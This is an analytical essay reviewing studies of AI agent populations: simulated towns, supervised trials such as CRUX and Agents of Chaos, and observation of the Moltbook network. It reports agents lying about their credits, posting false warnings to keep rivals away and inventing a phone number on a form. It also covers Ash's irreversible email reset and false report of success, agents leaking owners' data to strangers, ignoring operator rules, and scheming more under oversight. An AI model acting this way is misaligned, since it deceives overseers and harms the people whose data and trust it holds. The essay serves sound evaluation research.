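Neither test lets agents live alongside each other for long. The company Emergence AI built a simulated town for this purpose, and *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) ran five copies of it for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Every agent had a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and could use more than 120 tools. Agents constantly lost energy and died if they ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by describing their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings, although the rules forbade all three. Any agent could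 propose a new rule or a new resident, and proposals passed with 70% support.

All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and differed only in the models that ran the agents. Four towns each used a single model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The crime counts in the table below come from Emergence AI's web page, *Emergence World*, and most of the proposal counts come from Gizmodo.

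| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 26 | 55–85% |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 59 | about 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 10 | 55–85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 2 | no votes |

The Grok town lasted about four days. One agent punched another within hours, the victim hit back at once, and by the end of the first day five agents had broken the rules. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they also died out because they failed to do what they needed to stay alive. The Claude agents cast 332 votes, nearly all in favour, which counts as rubber-stamping on the scale that Akkil and colleagues devised.

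No town gained a resident. Agents in the mixed town approved a newcomer called Lux, and the system marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for the arrival and published a welcome letter.

Judged by crimes alone, the Claude town looks harmless. Yet it also had the most confirmed lies. Agents there told their neighbours that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the town's ledger showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. (The 18 come from only a handful of episodes, because a lie sent to five agents counts as five.)

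The researchers could confirm these lies only because the simulation records every transfer. A language model first flagged suspicious messages, but fewer than half of its accusations in the mixed and Gemini towns were correct. Some of the supposed lies were accurate complaints about real thefts. Messages were an equally poor guide to corruption. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but in all five towns together only two vote deals and no bribes went through. Someone studying a public network without a record of transfers could easily overestimate how much wrongdoing took place.

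### The same models in mixed company

The mixed town is the part of the study most relevant to open populations. It can be used to look for a population effect, a change in an agent's behaviour caused by which other agents it meets. For each model, Akkil and colleagues compared the share of its actions that broke the rules in its own town with the share in the mixed one.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
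|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Only Grok's behaviour changed much, and it improved. Retaliation could account for most of this. In the Grok town, attacks provoked counter-attacks, whereas calmer neighbours might not retaliate. If Grok agents attack unprovoked at a rate of 0.4%, each attack in their own town would need to provoke about 0.9 further attacks on average to bring the rate up to 4.6%. This explanation is only a guess, but researchers could check it against the logs that Akkil and colleagues have released.

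Emergence AI draws more attention to the tiny rise for Claude. On its web page, the company suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three actions by one agent, Kade. After a Gemini agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home and the town library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. In the Claude town, Kade had the same role and committed none in 1,826. If Kade's underlying rate had been the same in both towns, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of seeing none in the shorter record. Chance is a less likely explanation than that figure suggests, because the other nine Claude agents in that town committed no crimes either. Retaliating against an arsonist and picking up the neighbours' habits would both be population effects, but they call for different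 remedies. Removing Flora would have ended the provocation, but it wouldn't have reversed a habit that had already spread.

Agents running the same model also behaved differently. Flora and Mira, two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, committed 216 of the 237 violations the paper counts there. The third committed three, even though its role was to stir up conflict. With so much variation among three agents, the small fall in Gemini's overall rate means very little.

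### How much weight the towns can bear

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report similar overall outcomes each time, but they publish figures from only one representative run per town. The ten agents in a town constantly react to each other, so each run is closer to one observation than to ten. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't enough data to rank the models.

The reported counts are also inconsistent. The company's web page gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper gives 237. The paper gives the number of fires Flora set as 56 in one passage and 28 in another. These discrepancies may come from different counting rules, but they are a reason to trust the broad pattern more than any particular number.

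Some of the interpretations are doubtful too. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues think could reflect restraint emerging within the population. The levelling-off could also be explained by the deaths of seven of the ten agents, which happened at about the same time according to the company's web page. The paper and the web page also differ on whether an operator could step in. According to the paper, early warnings look feasible because the towns diverged within a week. According to the web page, agent societies collapse so suddenly that monitoring may be too slow, and one published run per town is too little evidence to settle the question.

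The bigger problem is that the crimes are part of a game. The agents' instructions list punching among the ways to gain influence, then add that violence is criminal. The arson tool's description reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that takes these as an invitation to play a villain might never sabotage a customer's database. The instructions were the same in every town, so they can't by themselves explain why the towns turned out differently. But we can't tell whether the models differed in their willingness to do harm or in their willingness to play a role.

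Emergence AI also has a stake in the result, since it built the platform, ran the study and uses the findings to argue for formally verified safety systems. The study used cheap model variants to save money, and newer models have since superseded them. The towns were partly open to the outside world, since they received live weather, news and search results. But the agents couldn't rob or burn anything outside the simulation, and outsiders couldn't add their own agents.

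### Changing one thing at a time

A simpler simulated world makes up for some of these weaknesses through repetition. *TerraLingua* (2026), from the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, puts 20 agents on a grid where they look for food, talk, steal energy from each other and reproduce. All run on the same small DeepSeek model, and none lives longer than 100 time steps. They can also leave notes on the grid that other agents can read and edit long after a note's author has died.

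The researchers ran a baseline version and seven variants, five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. All but one of the variants changed a single feature. The table gives the average time until the population died out or the run ended, for the baseline and five of the variants.

| Version | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,671 |
| No motivation in the prompt | 1,590 |
| Prompt that encourages creativity | 108 |
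| Memory of 20 steps instead of one | 755 |
| Memory of 20 steps and plentiful food | 419 |
| Notes that no agent can read | 2,251 |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote plenty of notes but neglected to gather food and reproduce, so their populations barely outlasted the founding generation. Nothing in the prompt sounds dangerous, and these agents would probably have scored as unusually productive in a short test.

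The food result shows why it helps to change one feature at a time. Agents with plentiful food and long memories survived for 419 steps, compared with 1,671 for agents with scarce food and shorter memories. Agents with scarce food and the same long memories, the fair comparison for the effect of food, survived for 755 steps. Longer memory therefore accounts for more than half of the drop.

Populations lasted longest when agents could not read each other's notes, perhaps because they had less to process. But these agents helped each other less and had the highest rate of aggression of any version, at 0.12 recorded incidents per agent. Shared notes seem to have supported cooperation, though one agent abused them by posting a false warning that food was scarce in the south. It stated in its private reasoning that it wanted to keep the others away.

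*TerraLingua* supports firmer causal conclusions than the towns do, but about a narrower subject. Agents are born and die, but they all share one model, so the population isn't open to agents from other makers. Five runs are few given how widely survival times varied. Language models also labelled the behaviour, which is a concern after the grading errors in *OpenAgentSafety*. A rule about notes on a grid may not hold for files shared by a company's agents, although it would be worth testing there.

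### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested. Test results become less reliable if the model then behaves differently. It might follow a rule because it expects someone to check, or break one because its actions seem to have no real consequences.

So far, there is better evidence on whether models can recognize tests than on how recognition affects their behavior. In OpenAI's 2026 replay study, a detector model could nearly always tell traditional tests from real conversations, so those tests evidently contain plenty of clues. This result doesn't establish that the models taking the tests noticed the clues or acted on them.

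Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it believes it is in a test and 5% of the time when it believes the situation is real. If it can tell the two apart as well as the detector can, it will misbehave in about 1.0% of tests and 4.8% of real conversations. The tests would then understate the real rate of misbehavior by a factor of more than four, and running more of them would not correct the error. If the model misbehaves equally often whatever it believes, its ability to recognize tests does not bias the results.

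To find out which is true, a researcher has to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same, for example by removing the clues and rerunning the test. Replaying real conversations comes close to this for chatbots. Agents are harder to test this way because they can look around and notice that a website has no other visitors or that a company's files all date from the same afternoon.

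Agents may not always behave better when they think someone is watching. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark in which stronger oversight sometimes raised the rate of scheming, by up to 25%. In the simulated towns, agents may have behaved worse than they otherwise would because they recognized the setting as a game, where arson is harmless.

We can't use the towns to measure evaluation awareness, because the agents didn't have to infer that they were in a simulation. Each agent's prompt identified it as an AI in "Emergence World" and named the model it ran on. Emergence AI reports that Mira began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects, testing whether its posts on the town billboard could influence them. We can't tell from this anecdote whether Mira would have acted differently in a town that seemed real, because there was no such town for comparison.

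### What control buys

Most of these experiments' findings would be very hard to establish in open deployment. *TerraLingua* could make every note unreadable and leave the rest of its world unchanged, which nobody can do to Moltbook. It could also run each version of the world several times. If all five runs of one version outlasted all five runs of another, the probability of that result by chance alone would be 1 in 252. An open network has only one history, and its members change during a study. Chen and colleagues could give 15 different agents the same tasks, while agents in open deployment rarely face the same situation. Simulation also prevents real damage, as when Flora burned down a library that existed only in the experiment.

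The drawback is that the researchers have to supply everything the agents encounter. In the simulated towns, nobody made real money by cheating an agent, and no agent built by someone else arrived with its own purposes. A designer can simulate such participants, but if the designer guesses their behaviour wrongly, repeating the experiment won't correct the error.

Researchers can check those guesses by forecasting from the closed test and comparing the forecast with what happens after release, as OpenAI did with its chatbots. Akkil and colleagues did not compare their towns with a deployed population, so we don't yet know whether we can predict anything about a network of thousands from a mixed town of ten agents.

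## Supervised trials with real people and services

In a supervised trial, researchers let an agent deal with real people or live services while they watch and can step in. They don't have to guess how an app reviewer or a mischievous colleague will behave, because both are real. But they lose most of the control that a simulation offers, and whenever they help or stop the agent, they change the result they are trying to observe.

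### What counts as an open-world evaluation

Most of the thinking about how to run such trials concerns ability rather than safety. Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to decide whether a study is an open-world evaluation:

- **Openness:** does the agent deal with live users, services or platforms?
- **Complexity and duration:** would the task take a person days or weeks, with many steps that depend on each other?
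- **Number of tasks:** are there few enough tasks for someone to inspect each run closely?
- **Human intervention:** may people help when the agent hits an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under study?
- **Method of evaluation:** does the verdict rest mainly on reading the logs, rather than on a score?

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation is open-world or an ordinary benchmark, and the same tasks can fall into either category. For example, OpenAI's GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, closely resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work by hand, but works more like an ordinary benchmark when a language model grades it.

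Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do. They can overstate it because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, and because test questions leak into training data. They can understate it because a capable agent may fail over a trivial obstacle, such as a rate limit or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), and nobody can clear these by hand across hundreds of tasks. Some tasks are also far too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Anthropic's experiment in which agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000.

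An open-world evaluation measures the best an agent can do with a generous budget and some help. This makes sense as an early warning, since an ability that appears only under favourable conditions today may soon be common. It is less suited to studying safety, where the worst runs matter more than the best one. Helping an agent past an obstacle can also remove the situation in which it would have misbehaved. Most of the safety evidence from these trials comes from the logs.

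Kapoor and colleagues list severe limits to these trials. Other groups can't reproduce a run exactly, and two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. A single success shows that a result is possible but not that it is likely. Judging the output takes experts, and human help makes it hard to tell how much the agent achieved by itself. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so even careful readers will miss things. The internet also keeps changing, so the same task will be a different test a year later.

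### An app for Apple's store

The first trial in the CRUX series tested whether an agent could publish an iPhone app. The researchers wanted a simple app because they were interested in the bureaucracy around it: security certificates, compliance forms, a privacy policy at a public web address, and a review by a company they didn't control. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness on a virtual Mac with broad permissions, and gave it email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Two rehearsals that stopped before submission to Apple exposed bugs in the set-up.

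The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four of those times had nothing to do with the agent's ability. Apple's rules and the researchers' safeguards required a person at certain points, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth was avoidable. The agent lost track of login details the researchers had given it, and a team member had to prompt it to look again. It then found a stored access key and used that to continue.

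The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the harness to wake the agent every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its memory files without being prompted, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

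The most interesting event for safety came when Apple's form asked for a phone number and the agent made one up, choosing a number reserved for fiction. It didn't ask the researchers for a number, although it did ask them for help with the missing login details. Apple approved the app despite the made-up number, a sound switch that did nothing, and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors, so a score based on the outcome would have recorded a clean success.

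The researchers supervising the agent didn't catch the invented number in time either. They checked on the agent daily, but it had submitted its forms within the first hour. A person still had to release the app before it could go on sale, but the researchers noticed the number only when they reviewed the logs. They now recommend having a second agent watch the first in real time.

We can't tell from the trial why the agent invented the number. Kapoor and colleagues had told it that they were evaluating it and would judge it on avoidable requests for human help. They defend this disclosure by arguing that publishing an app proves the ability whether or not the agent knows it is being tested. That argument holds for ability but not for honesty, because an agent that loses marks for asking questions has a reason to make up answers. They acknowledge that their framing may have had this effect.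 To find out, someone would have to repeat the trial with different instructions.

### Six days on a research question

A later study in the series, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results as if they were conference submissions. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 in model credits and extra computing power for experiments.

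The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, who never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings.

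This verdict covers two papers and models from mid-2026, and newer models may do much better. The more durable finding for safety is that the agents ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. They also spent less than half of their credits, although they could see the balance and the researchers had encouraged them to use it. An overlong paper harms nobody, but an operator who writes "ask me before you email a customer" in an agent's instructions is relying on the agent to remember that rule for days, which these agents often failed to do.

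Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two runs with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the failures came from a flaw peculiar to OpenClaw or to Claude. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, reports that they spent more than a hundred hours on the logs.

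### Twenty researchers against six agents

The CRUX agents dealt with services that weren't particularly trying to trick them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, lasting memory and unrestricted use of a command line, and could rewrite its own instruction files.

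The set-up was partly isolated. Every agent ran on its own virtual machine and talked to people over a private chat server, which kept the damage away from anyone's personal computer. But the email accounts were real, and Ash could post on Moltbook.

People also prompted most of what the agents did. OpenClaw's heartbeats and scheduled tasks often failed to run, and even after a software update the agents rarely started anything without explicit instructions. The study is therefore much better evidence about how agents respond to people than about what they do when left alone.

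The paper describes eleven failures, including cases in which agents leaked private data, let a stranger fill up an email server, passed unsafe practices to one another, and spread damaging claims about someone. It also describes five cases in which agents behaved safely. They recognised a malicious broadcast as a breach of policy, refused to help forge emails, declined to tamper with data files, resisted an attempt at manipulation, and coordinated over suspicious requests to see their configuration files.

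The researchers tested whether agents would take orders from people other than their owners (the paper's term for operators). The agents mostly did. Doug and Mira ran commands, listed and transferred files, and used internet services for people who gave no good reason and had no authority over them. Another agent, Ash, gave one such person a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine of them.

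The agents seem to have considered whether a request looked harmful, but hardly considered whether the person was entitled to make it. When a stranger asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug became suspicious and refused, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process. Jarvis refused to give out a social security number from an email, then disclosed it when asked for the whole email.

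An email tool that released messages only to the owner's verified account could have prevented the leaks by Ash and Jarvis. The check would have to run outside the model, because these agents could edit their own instructions.

**Reporting a job done.** A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash let slip that a secret existed, though not what it was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after some searching it proposed resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked for confirmation, which the researcher gave twice. Ash then carried out the reset and reported that the secret was gone.

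Ash had wiped only the email software on its own machine. When its owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website, the message containing the secret was still there. The agent had lost access to its email, and its owner had to set everything up again.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that Ash faced a conflict between obeying its owner and protecting someone else's secret, though they acknowledge that the case doesn't establish this. A simpler explanation for the false report is that the reset command succeeded and Ash took this to mean that the task had succeeded too. Someone who read only the log could easily make the same mistake, since the log would show a successful reset. Exposing the error required checking the mailbox itself. Close reading of logs, the main method of open-world evaluation, therefore needs to be combined with this kind of check on the state of the world.

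People can also easily misread what agents are doing. Early in the study, an owner panicked at what looked like an endless exchange between two agents and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been keeping the exchange going by joining in every few messages. The researchers then deliberately created a real loop by instructing two agents to answer each other. It lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

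In another case, a researcher whom Ash had named in a public post used guilt to extract one concession after another, until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but answered whenever someone new addressed it. The harness had no mute function, so according to the paper, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed here.

### A shop, a market and a village

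Two weeks is a short trial for an agent that might run for years, but the results of a longer trial can have many explanations. Anthropic's office shop ran for months. It lost money in the first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and rarely had a losing week in the second, with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. But besides changing the model, Anthropic had given the shopkeeper a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost, and had instructed it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts these forced checks among the most useful changes.

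After Anthropic installed an agent as the shopkeeper's manager, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but these figures are misleading. The manager approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so much of the money was lost in other ways. It was also careless with figures, understating the gap to its own sales target by about $64 in one message. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the manager.

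The agents still made mistakes that a person had to catch. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids. The shopkeeper offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and announced that another employee had been elected the company's actual chief executive. These interventions were sensible, but because of them nobody knows whether the agents would have signed the onion contract or found the problem themselves.

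The customers' behavior also changed. Anthropic reports that its staff grew tired of pestering the shopkeeper agent for deals, which helped the agent's results. An agent can therefore seem to get safer because people have stopped testing it. Kapoor and colleagues recount that when *Wall Street Journal* reporters tried the agent, they still talked it into giving away stock.

Andon Labs has since found a steadier supply of new customers by opening a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, it gave the agent that runs the shop $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Within two weeks of opening, the agent had hired staff, mixed up their schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need.

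None of this shows which model makes a better or safer shopkeeper, because model, tools and customers all changed together. A live trial can avoid that problem by assigning models at random. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week trading belongings on behalf of the company's San Francisco staff. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* describes four simultaneous versions of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and two used a random mix of Opus and the smaller Haiku 4.5. People exchanged goods in only one version, and Anthropic waited until the end to reveal which one it was and which model had represented each person.

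Because the models were assigned to people at random, a consistent difference in the deals would be hard to explain by differences in the people or their belongings. Anthropic used this design to study bargaining, but researchers could also use it to compare how often two models give away private information. The comparison is less realistic, however, because only one of the four markets had real consequences and most of the deals were never carried out.

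AI Village, run by the group AI Digest, gives agents much more freedom. Models from several companies each have a computer, share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity or organising an event. It began in April 2025 and costs about $50,000 a year, according to Kapoor and colleagues, who list setup as the human role. The population is still closed in the sense used here, because AI Digest chooses every member.

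One goal was to run an experiment on people. According to AI Digest's *Research Robots*, the agents decided to study how much people trust AI recommendations. GPT-5 wrote a plan, and the others went along with it. Claude Opus 4.1 insisted on 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, or 1.4 people per condition. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then made up rooms and time slots for the sessions.

This resembles the invented phone number, but it is more dangerous because other agents in a shared chat may base their plans on the invention. It can also affect outsiders, as when agents in the village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Models from late 2025 did noticeably better than earlier ones, but the village's goals changed along with its members, so its history is a poor measure of how much the models improved.

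### From a failure to a failure rate

One documented failure proves that a weakness exists, and a full log can show how the failure happened. Shapira and colleagues aimed only to do this, and they say they weren't estimating failure rates. Their eleven failures and five refusals don't amount to a 69% failure rate, because the participants were trying to cause trouble, the researchers chose cases that illustrate different problems, and nobody counted the ordinary requests that went well.

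The study also cannot show whether Kimi or Claude is safer, because the agents using each model ran on separate servers, had different owners and faced different attacks. Even a fair comparison would need many runs. Suppose two agents each invent data in 30% of their runs. If each runs once, there is a 42% chance that exactly one of them invents data and looks less honest, even though the two are identical.

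Once a trial has revealed a kind of failure, researchers can often use a benchmark to measure how frequently it occurs. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents write 15 scientific papers each, following directions from scientists at American national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. These failures are much like Ash's false report. A single trial of each agent could not have produced this rate, though the rate for agents handling email may be far higher or lower.

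This division of labour supports the weak claim better than the strong one. Several of the failures didn't need a live setting. *OpenAgentSafety* had already found agents obeying a fired employee in its sealed office, and anyone could add a form that demands an unknown phone number to a benchmark. The aftermath of Ash's email episode would have been much harder to script. Ash described the episode in a post on Moltbook, and the next day acquaintances told the researchers that a stranger's agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting confidential information. The email was still in the mailbox, so the other agent had apparently believed Ash's false report and turned it into an accusation.

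## Observation of agents on a public social network

Moltbook, where Ash posted its account of the deleted email, has given researchers millions of public messages between agents they neither built nor controlled. It is a forum much like Reddit, where agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch.

In practice, people could easily get into Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that security researchers at the company Wiz found the site's database unsecured within days of the launch. About 17,000 human accounts ran its claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent. Moltbook went offline for about two days, and owners had to log their agents in again when it returned.

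Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on March 10 and put the site's team into Superintelligence Labs, its AI division. The site is still running. In June, its own counter showed 2.9 million registered agents, but people had verified only about 207,000 of them.

### What outsiders could record

Researchers could read Moltbook through its programming interface without joining. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, requested the newest 50 posts every two minutes and collected 2.6 million posts and 1.2 million comments over 78 days. Their archive includes each account's name, self-description, score and sometimes its owner's X handle, but not the agent's underlying model, its operator's instructions or its tool calls.

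This method can capture at most 36,000 posts a day, which was enough on most days. On February 9, however, agents published about 371,000 posts, nearly all for a token-trading scheme, and Gautam and colleagues estimate that their collector caught fewer than a tenth of them. Comment coverage is even less complete, and the archive contains at least one comment for only 24% of the posts that received any.

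Other datasets have different gaps. *Form Without Function*, which covers 40 days, dates the surge in posting to February 11 and 12, with up to 149,000 posts a day. Two studies of the same month can therefore describe quite different populations.

### Signs of self-regulation

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) searched 39,026 posts for language that might prompt another agent to act and found it in 18.4% of them. Replies to those posts were more likely to contain warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this", which Manik and Wang interpret as agents enforcing norms.

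The word list for identifying action-inducing language includes "do", "use" and "should", so a harmless question like "What do you think?" could count as action-inducing. Posts about running code would also attract replies that mention risk even if nobody disapproved. The dataset has only 5,712 comments, about one for every seven posts.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a clearer violation, spam from the token scheme mbc-20. They followed 148,335 agents for a month in which this spam made up 57% of all posts. Each spam post carries the same machine-readable signature, so a simple program can find them. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, 886 posts discussed the scheme in ordinary language, and 305 of those complained about it. Some complaints came from communities that the spam hadn't reached.

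Some accounts object to spam, but there were roughly 600,000 scheme posts, or about 2,000 for every complaint. A complaint enforces a norm only if it changes the offender's behavior, and a script that repeatedly posts the same text won't respond to criticism.

Feng and colleagues also report that agents respond to social rewards. They computed the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one, and took a share above one half as a sign that success had encouraged the agent to post more. The effect looked strongest among agents with high karma, the site's running score of approval.

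This measure depends on how much an agent posts, even if upvotes have no effect. If the best post is equally likely to fall anywhere in a series of n posts, the expected share is

(n − 1) / 2n,

which is 0 for one post, 0.25 for two and 0.45 for ten. Part of the difference could therefore arise simply because high-karma agents posted more. Early posts also had less competition. According to *Form Without Function*, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% after February 5, when Moltbook told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours and the number of posts exploded. An agent's most popular post would then tend to be an early one, with most of its posting still to come. It's also possible that the operator noticed the upvotes and told the agent to post more.

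### Signs of empty imitation

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days. The agents resembled a society in what they talked about, which included government, trade and a lobster-themed religion. But 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and only 4.1% of the links between commenters ran in both directions. About half of the comments were exact copies of other comments.

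*Form Without Function* found much the same over a longer period. In that study, 91.4% of Moltbook authors never commented under their own posts, whereas Reddit authors take part in roughly 30–40% of their own threads. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which also compares the two platforms, found that exchanges on Moltbook were mostly one-way and that community names were a poorer guide to content than on Reddit.

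De Marzo, Marin and Garcia emphasise the similarities with human sites. A few agents and posts get most of the attention, and interest in a post fades with time. These patterns are compatible with the low reciprocity because they concern how attention is distributed, not whether agents converse. Thousands of scripts that reply to whatever is at the top of a feed might produce the same patterns.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | Comments | Two-way links | Main reading |
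|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | to early February | 14,490 | 5,712 | – | self-regulation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Jan 28 – Feb 5 | 27,269 | 345,580 | 4.1% | imitation and hazard |
| Li | Jan 27 – Feb 10 | 55,932 | 447,043 | 1.1% | human steering |
| Feng and colleagues | Jan 27 – Feb 28 | 148,335 | 3.2 million | 2.9% | partial self-regulation |
| *Form Without Function* | Jan 27 – Mar 9 | 120,811 | 6.7 million | 3.3% | imitation and hazard |

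Missing comments lower the measured reciprocity, which is the share of links that are returned. If a dataset catches each link with probability q, the measured share is about q times the true share. Li's dataset has 11.6% of the comments posted during the period, so a true share of about 9% could show up as 1.1%. But *Form Without Function* has 15 times as many comments and still finds only 3.3%, compared with the 22–60% it cites for human platforms, though the 22% is for Twitter users following each other, which isn't quite the same thing. I think the low reciprocity is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

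The findings on conversation depth are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found no thread more than four replies deep, while *Form Without Function* found one 47 levels deep. Even the second crawl missed many nested replies, because the site's interface didn't give access to all of them.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Manik and Wang call toxic replies rare, but *Form Without Function* classifies 27.6% of 2.5 million items as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Only 3.1% fall into its "toxic" category, which covers insults and hate speech. Most of the rest is manipulative rhetoric and scams, which Manik and Wang's search for hostile language would miss.

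Some observations support either reading. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found that negative posts attracted more replies, but that most of these were neutral. They suggest that agent networks may dampen emotional extremes. However, an advertisement pasted under an angry post also counts as a neutral reply. *Form Without Function* reports that a classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts above them, so some of the apparent calm may be inattention.

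### The hazard and the bot farm

*When Agents Talk* identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues argue that the site rewards attacks. Posts containing attacks had an average score of 309, six times the average for normal posts. The four top-scoring posts on the site, with 586,000 to 731,000 points each, all tried to turn agents against their restrictions or against people.

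Those four scores are probably fake. *Form Without Function* covers a longer period but reports no post with more than 7,858 upvotes. Zhang and colleagues describe a post that included working code for exploiting the voting system. Three of the four top posts came from accounts that Li links to a bot farm, a group of accounts that flooded the site with comments on February 5. Those three accounts and a fourth wrote 28% of the comments in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, which ends that day.

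The fake scores greatly raise the average. Zhang and colleagues detected 15,915 attacks in posts and comments combined. Even if all of them were posts, the top four would account for 174 of the 309 points in the average. Without those four, attack posts would score at most 2.6 times as high as normal ones, and some of the remaining votes may be fake too.

Reports of leaked passwords and keys call for similar caution. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like access keys. *Form Without Function* tried to validate the credentials it found and confirmed none, though some could have expired before the test.

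### Who wrote the posts?

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. The method relies on the regular timing of an agent's heartbeats. Li measured the time between each account's posts and computed the coefficient of variation,

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval.

Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the first group and 54.8% into the second. (*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* put human steering at only 15–20%.)

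But a regular timer doesn't guarantee regular posts. The table shows what the formula gives for agents that nobody prompts.

| Behaviour of an unprompted agent | CoV | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|
| One post at every wake-up | 0 | autonomous |
| One post at a random half of wake-ups | 0.71 | unclear |
| Three quick posts at every wake-up | 1.41 | human-influenced |
| One post every four hours for a week, then one every 30 minutes for five days | 1.22 | human-influenced |

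The last row matters because Moltbook shortened the recommended interval midway through Li's study. An agent that decides at random whether to post counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three quarters of its wake-ups. The method can also make the opposite error and count a spammer's script as autonomous, since a script can post exactly on schedule.

*Form Without Function* draws the opposite conclusion from the same statistic. It found that 99 of the 100 most active persistent accounts had irregular timing, and took this as evidence of automation because the accounts acted in rapid bursts. The busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is too fast for a person typing but possible with a script that a person wrote. Irregular timing doesn't show whether a person, a simple script or a language model decided what to post.

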